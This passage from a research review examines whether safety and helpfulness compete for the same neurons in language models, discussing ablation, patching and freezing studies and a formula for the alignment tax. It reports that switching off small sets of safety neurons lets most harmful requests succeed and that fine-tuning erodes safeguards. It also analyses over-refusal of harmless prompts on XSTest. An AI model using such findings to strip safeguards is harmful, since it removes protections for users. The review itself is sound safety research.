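The accuracy figure counts wrongful refusals but combines them with missed harmful answers, and the two errors have different consequences. It would be more useful to report the share of good answers lost and the share of harmful answers stopped. It would also help to include ordinary requests, because all five benchmarks in this experiment consist of attempts to obtain harmful answers or questions that test for them. A classifier trained on such material might treat a harmless question about medicine or locks like a dangerous one.

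In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later built a detector called SIREN that also reads neurons inside the model. They select neurons by how well simple classifiers can recognize harmful content from them, whereas Chen and colleagues selected the neurons that safety training had changed most. Predictive value is the more natural criterion for a filter, and a neuron can help detect harm without being involved in the conflict between safety and helpfulness.

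## What other studies found about separating safety from usefulness

Tanwar and Atanasova at the University of Copenhagen ran the closest independent test of the overlap claim. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, using six base models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families. They trained each base model separately for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both together, with three random seeds each time. The largest model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and as reward models, they all score answers instead of writing them. But unlike Chen and colleagues, Tanwar and Atanasova adjusted all the weights in training and included models trained for both goals, called combined models below.

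### Overlap in reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova ranked each model's neurons by their average activation on texts for the model's own goal and kept the top 10%. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. The 2024 overlap would be 60% on this measure if both sets had 20,000 neurons.

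The baseline of 30% is high because the selected neurons are concentrated in the late layers. The baseline corrects for this, but not for neurons that are active on almost any text. Ranking by average activation favours such neurons even more than the change score does, and both kinds of model start from the same base model. The harmlessness set also overlapped by 50% with the set from the combined models, which had learned from the same harmlessness data. So 50% may be the usual overlap between two reward models built on the same base model. A comparison with a model trained for a third, unrelated goal would have tested this.

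### What removing the neurons does

Tanwar and Atanasova tested what the neurons do in the combined models by setting the neurons' activations to zero. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points.

| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 50.5 |
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness set only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
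| Helpfulness set only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly matter more. There may also be more of them, since two equal sets with 50% overlap have twice as many shared neurons as either has unshared ones. But their number alone would hardly explain such a large difference.

RewardBench, one of the three benchmarks, has 17 tests in which the model chooses between two answers, so guessing gives 50%. Removing the shared neurons moved 16 of the 17 scores closer to 50%, and the other changed by less than two points. For example, accuracy on a test of ordinary instructions fell from 94% to 73%, while accuracy on an adversarial test rose from 21% to 36%. The models chose less consistently in general, and the rises partly cancelled the falls in the averages. This shows that the shared neurons are important, but not that safety and helpfulness compete for them.

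### Opposition or guesswork on XSTest

The same question arises for refusal. On XSTest, a model that always prefers refusing gets every dangerous prompt right and every harmless one wrong. The table shows accuracy on both kinds of prompt before and after Tanwar and Atanasova removed the top 10% of neurons for each model's goal. The last column is the mean of the two scores, which shows how well the model tells dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

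| Training goal | Should refuse | Should answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 → 71.2 | 5.8 → 32.8 | 52.2 → 52.0 |
| Helpfulness | 11.5 → 27.5 | 91.4 → 70.1 | 51.4 → 48.8 |
| Both | 86.1 → 52.4 | 63.9 → 61.0 | 75.0 → 56.7 |

Removing the neurons from the harmlessness models lowered accuracy by 27.49 points where refusing was right and raised it by 27.07 points where answering was right. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons for one goal inhibit the other. But a weaker preference for refusing would also produce both changes, and both scores moved towards 50%. Mean accuracy barely changed because the models could hardly tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones even before the removal. Reward scores also moved closer to zero, which fits a drift towards guessing.

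GPT-2 medium's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 39.4% on prompts that call for a refusal and rose from 6.0% to 70.9% on the others. Guessing can't explain this reversal in preference. The other five harmlessness models stayed on the same side of 50% on both tests, and GPT-2 large hardly changed.

The combined models show better evidence of conflict between the two goals, but it comes from unshared neurons. Removing the neurons found only in the harmlessness set lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 82.3% where refusing was right and raised it from 62.3% to 68.5% where answering was right. The second score moved away from 50%, so this looks like a real shift from refusing to answering. The two goals can therefore conflict without shared neurons.

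The combined models also show that one network can learn much of the distinction that matters, since their mean score of 75% is far above that of either single-goal group. Training for both goals did lower accuracy on HH-RLHF's own validation data. In the SmolLM2 family, the combined models scored about 6 points below the average of the two single-goal models at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million, and only 1 point at 1.7 billion. If this trend continued, the gap would be negligible at seven billion parameters. But GPT-2 shows no such trend, with gaps of about 5, 4 and 6 points from the smallest model to the largest.

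### Patching the combined models

In another experiment, similar to the swap by Chen and colleagues, Tanwar and Atanasova copied activations into the combined model, once from the helpfulness model and once from the harmlessness model. They scored the result +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and 0.375 for both the corresponding random neurons and the unshared neurons. This result favours Chen and colleagues' explanation that the two goals pushed the combined model in opposite directions mainly through the neurons they share. The 2024 swap did not include a comparison with unshared neurons.

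The evidence is still thin. The score records only the direction of each change, not its size. If every patch had some effect, a score of −0.50 means that the two patches had opposite effects in three quarters of cases. On each of the two XSSTest tests the score was −0.33, or opposite effects in four of the six models. If the directions were random, at least four of six would be opposite about a third of the time. Full fine-tuning adds another uncertainty because it can change what a neuron does.

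On helpfulness tasks, shared neurons scored −0.039 and random ones scored 0.088, so there was hardly any sign of conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova call the shared neurons areas of conflict in general, but their patching results support this only for safety tasks. Those tasks include harmless questions that a model should answer, so the conflict may make the model less useful by causing unnecessary refusals. The results give little evidence that it affects the quality of ordinary answers.

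### Components that serve mainly safety

Other researchers have looked for parts of a model that serve safety alone. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to choose between complying and refusing, a simple decision that a few components could handle. They examined neurons and channels in the attention and feed-forward blocks of finished chat models. They measured a unit's importance for a set of texts as the variance of its activation multiplied by the squared length of its outgoing weight vector. They calculated this separately for safety and for utility (general ability), then removed groups of units to test the classification.

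| Type of unit | Llama2-7B-Chat | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 6.6% |
| Complex (the remainder, serving both) | 70.6% | 85.2% |

Removing the safety-critical units from Llama2 raised the success rate of harmful requests from 18% to 84% when the model had no standing safety instructions. Average accuracy on six tests of ability fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama3, the success rate rose from 29% to 93% and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.6%. These units, a small part of each model, therefore matter far more for safety than for ability.

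This is compatible with a large overlap, because Li and Kim classify most units as serving both purposes. The 5,000 or so safety neurons outside the helpfulness set in the 2024 study are also about 1.4% of Llama2's neurons. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two studies count different units and define usefulness differently. The categories also don't fully separate safety from usefulness, since removing the utility-critical units from Llama2 raised the success rate of harmful requests from 18% to 48%.

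Li and Kim then tested whether the classification helps protect a chat model's safeguards during further training, which can weaken them even when the data is harmless. After they trained Llama2 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating to 16.1% of the model's answers to dangerous requests, up from 0.3%. Freezing the safety-critical units and the top 6% of the complex ones during training reduced this to 7.2%, and freezing all the complex units reduced it to 4.5%. The model still performed about as well on ten tests of ability as after ordinary training. With LoRA, a common method that trains only a small number of added weights, the figure was 25.2%, so training fewer weights is not enough to protect safety.

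The best protection thus came from also freezing the complex units, which serve both purposes, but even this was incomplete. Training Llama3 on another instruction set, Dolly, raised the rate from 3% to 37.2%, and the rate still rose to 23.6% when the safety-critical and complex units were frozen.

Li and Kim proposed using the redundant units to reduce the alignment tax. They trained only the 20% of units classed as redundant in the original Llama-7B. Compared with full training, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 8.8% to 13.4%, and raised the score for answers to a first question on a chat test from 2.8 to 3.5. But it lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 37.8% to 33.7%. A more important limitation is that Li and Kim used general instruction training and assumed, without testing, that the result would carry over to safety training.

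In NC State's press release, *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, Kim says the researchers showed how to minimize the alignment tax while preserving safety during further training. The published experiments support the two parts of this claim separately. The freezing experiment preserved some of a model's existing safety, and the experiment with redundant units, which involved no safety training, reduced a loss of skill. Neither experiment measured whether the model refused more harmless requests.

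### Safety neurons in the attention blocks

If safety depends largely on attention, a search limited to feed-forward neurons will miss much of it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, define a neuron as one row or column of any weight matrix. They call it a safety neuron if switching it off changes the layer's output by more than a set threshold for every harmful query in their collection. Safety neurons made up less than 1% of the parameters. In Llama2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention blocks.

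Switching off these neurons raised the average success rate of harmful requests in this model from 4.2% to 87.2%, while average accuracy on two tests of ability fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised the success rate only to 6.0%. Chen and colleagues could not have found a similar result, because their training changed only the feed-forward neurons.

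Zhao and colleagues also trained only the safety neurons, using just 50 examples of refusals. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 65.5% to 2.0%, while accuracy on MMLU rose slightly, from 65.2% to 67.3%. This is good evidence that safety training need not reduce ability. But the ability tests covered only knowledge, science questions and mathematics. They did not measure unnecessary refusals, which training only on refusals might well encourage.

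Zhao and colleagues found it harder to separate safety from general ability completely. They used Wikipedia text to find "foundation neurons", which handle language in general, and trained only the safety neurons outside this group. When they then trained the models on mathematics, Llama2's harmful score rose from zero to 26, compared with 41 without the special safety training, and accuracy in mathematics was almost the same. They attribute the remaining harm to a shortage of safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons.

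### Small changes in opposite directions

Yang and colleagues found that toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect. They also measured whether DPO raised or lowered each feed-forward neuron's contribution to toxicity. To do this, they multiplied the neuron's activation by its value vector and measured how far the result pointed in a direction associated with toxic text. DPO reduced this contribution in 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and increased it in most of the others. The fall in toxicity was the net result of many small changes that partly cancelled each other out.

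They then set the neurons whose contribution had fallen to their average activations after DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.278, close to the 0.241 that DPO achieved. They patched about 240,000 neurons, compared with 20,000 in the 2024 study. The two results are compatible because the studies used different training methods and examined different behaviours. But if DPO changes most neurons a little, almost any two goals will share neurons, so the important question is whether their changes work against each other. Repeating the method with a direction for helpfulness could show which neurons help one goal but harm the other.

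### Shared neurons without conflict

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a way to state this difference mathematically. Young treats a model's internal state as a point in a space of many dimensions, where safety increases in one direction and each capability in another. If $v$ is the safety direction, with length 1, and $P_C$ projects onto the subspace that the capability directions span, the tax rate is

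$$\tau = \lVert P_C v\rVert^2.$$

The tax rate $\tau$ is 0 if safety is perpendicular to every capability and 1 if the safety direction lies entirely within the capability subspace. With a single capability at an angle $\alpha$ to safety, $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$. If training can move the state by at most a distance $B$, the largest gain in safety that leaves the capability unchanged is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. At an angle of 60°, the tax rate is 0.25, and this gain is about 87% of what would be possible without that restriction. The rate of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the capability is lost.

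Under this definition, safety and helpfulness can share neurons without conflicting. Suppose a model has two neurons, and safety increases along $(1,1)$ and helpfulness along $(1,-1)$. Both directions use both neurons equally, but they are perpendicular because $1\times1 + 1\times(-1) = 0$, so the tax rate is zero. Raising both activations by 1 improves safety and leaves helpfulness unchanged. Raising the first and lowering the second by 1 improves helpfulness and leaves safety unchanged.

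Suppose two neurons' activations both start at 0, safety training moves them to $(1,1)$, and helpfulness training moves them to $(1,-1)$. Each neuron has the same change score in both cases, so the overlap is 100%. Replacing the safety-trained model's activations with those of the helpfulness-trained model makes it less safe and more helpful, as in the 2024 swap. But a model with activations $(2,0)$ would have the full gain in both safety and helpfulness, since $(1,1) + (1,-1) = (2,0)$. The goals are therefore compatible, even though the second neuron takes different values in the two single-goal models.

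Reaching $(2,0)$ requires a larger change than reaching either goal alone. Young also considers two alignment goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, that share a limited training budget. If both gain equally, each gains at most $\cos(\theta/2)$ of what it could alone, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. This is 87% at 60°, 71% at 90°, 50% at 120° and 0% at 180°. Even perpendicular goals therefore compete a little when the amount training can change the model is limited, as it is under DPO's penalty for drifting from the frozen copy.

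The tax rate has a serious weakness as a measure of conflict because squaring the cosine removes its sign. Angles of 60° and 120° both give a tax rate of 0.25, but moving straight towards safety improves the capability at 60° and harms it at 120°. Young recognizes that capability gains can sometimes help safety, but describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, where gaining safety means losing an almost equal amount of capability. The formulas instead imply that the two rise together at 0° and that the hardest case is 180°, where the tax rate is also 1.

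Young assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to linear directions and that training changes the model only slightly, and does not measure the angles in any real model. The study of preference vectors found a positive cosine similarity between helpfulness and harmlessness, meaning an angle below 90°. But it compared changes to the models' weights, so the angle between the two goals in the activations of the shared neurons has still not been measured.
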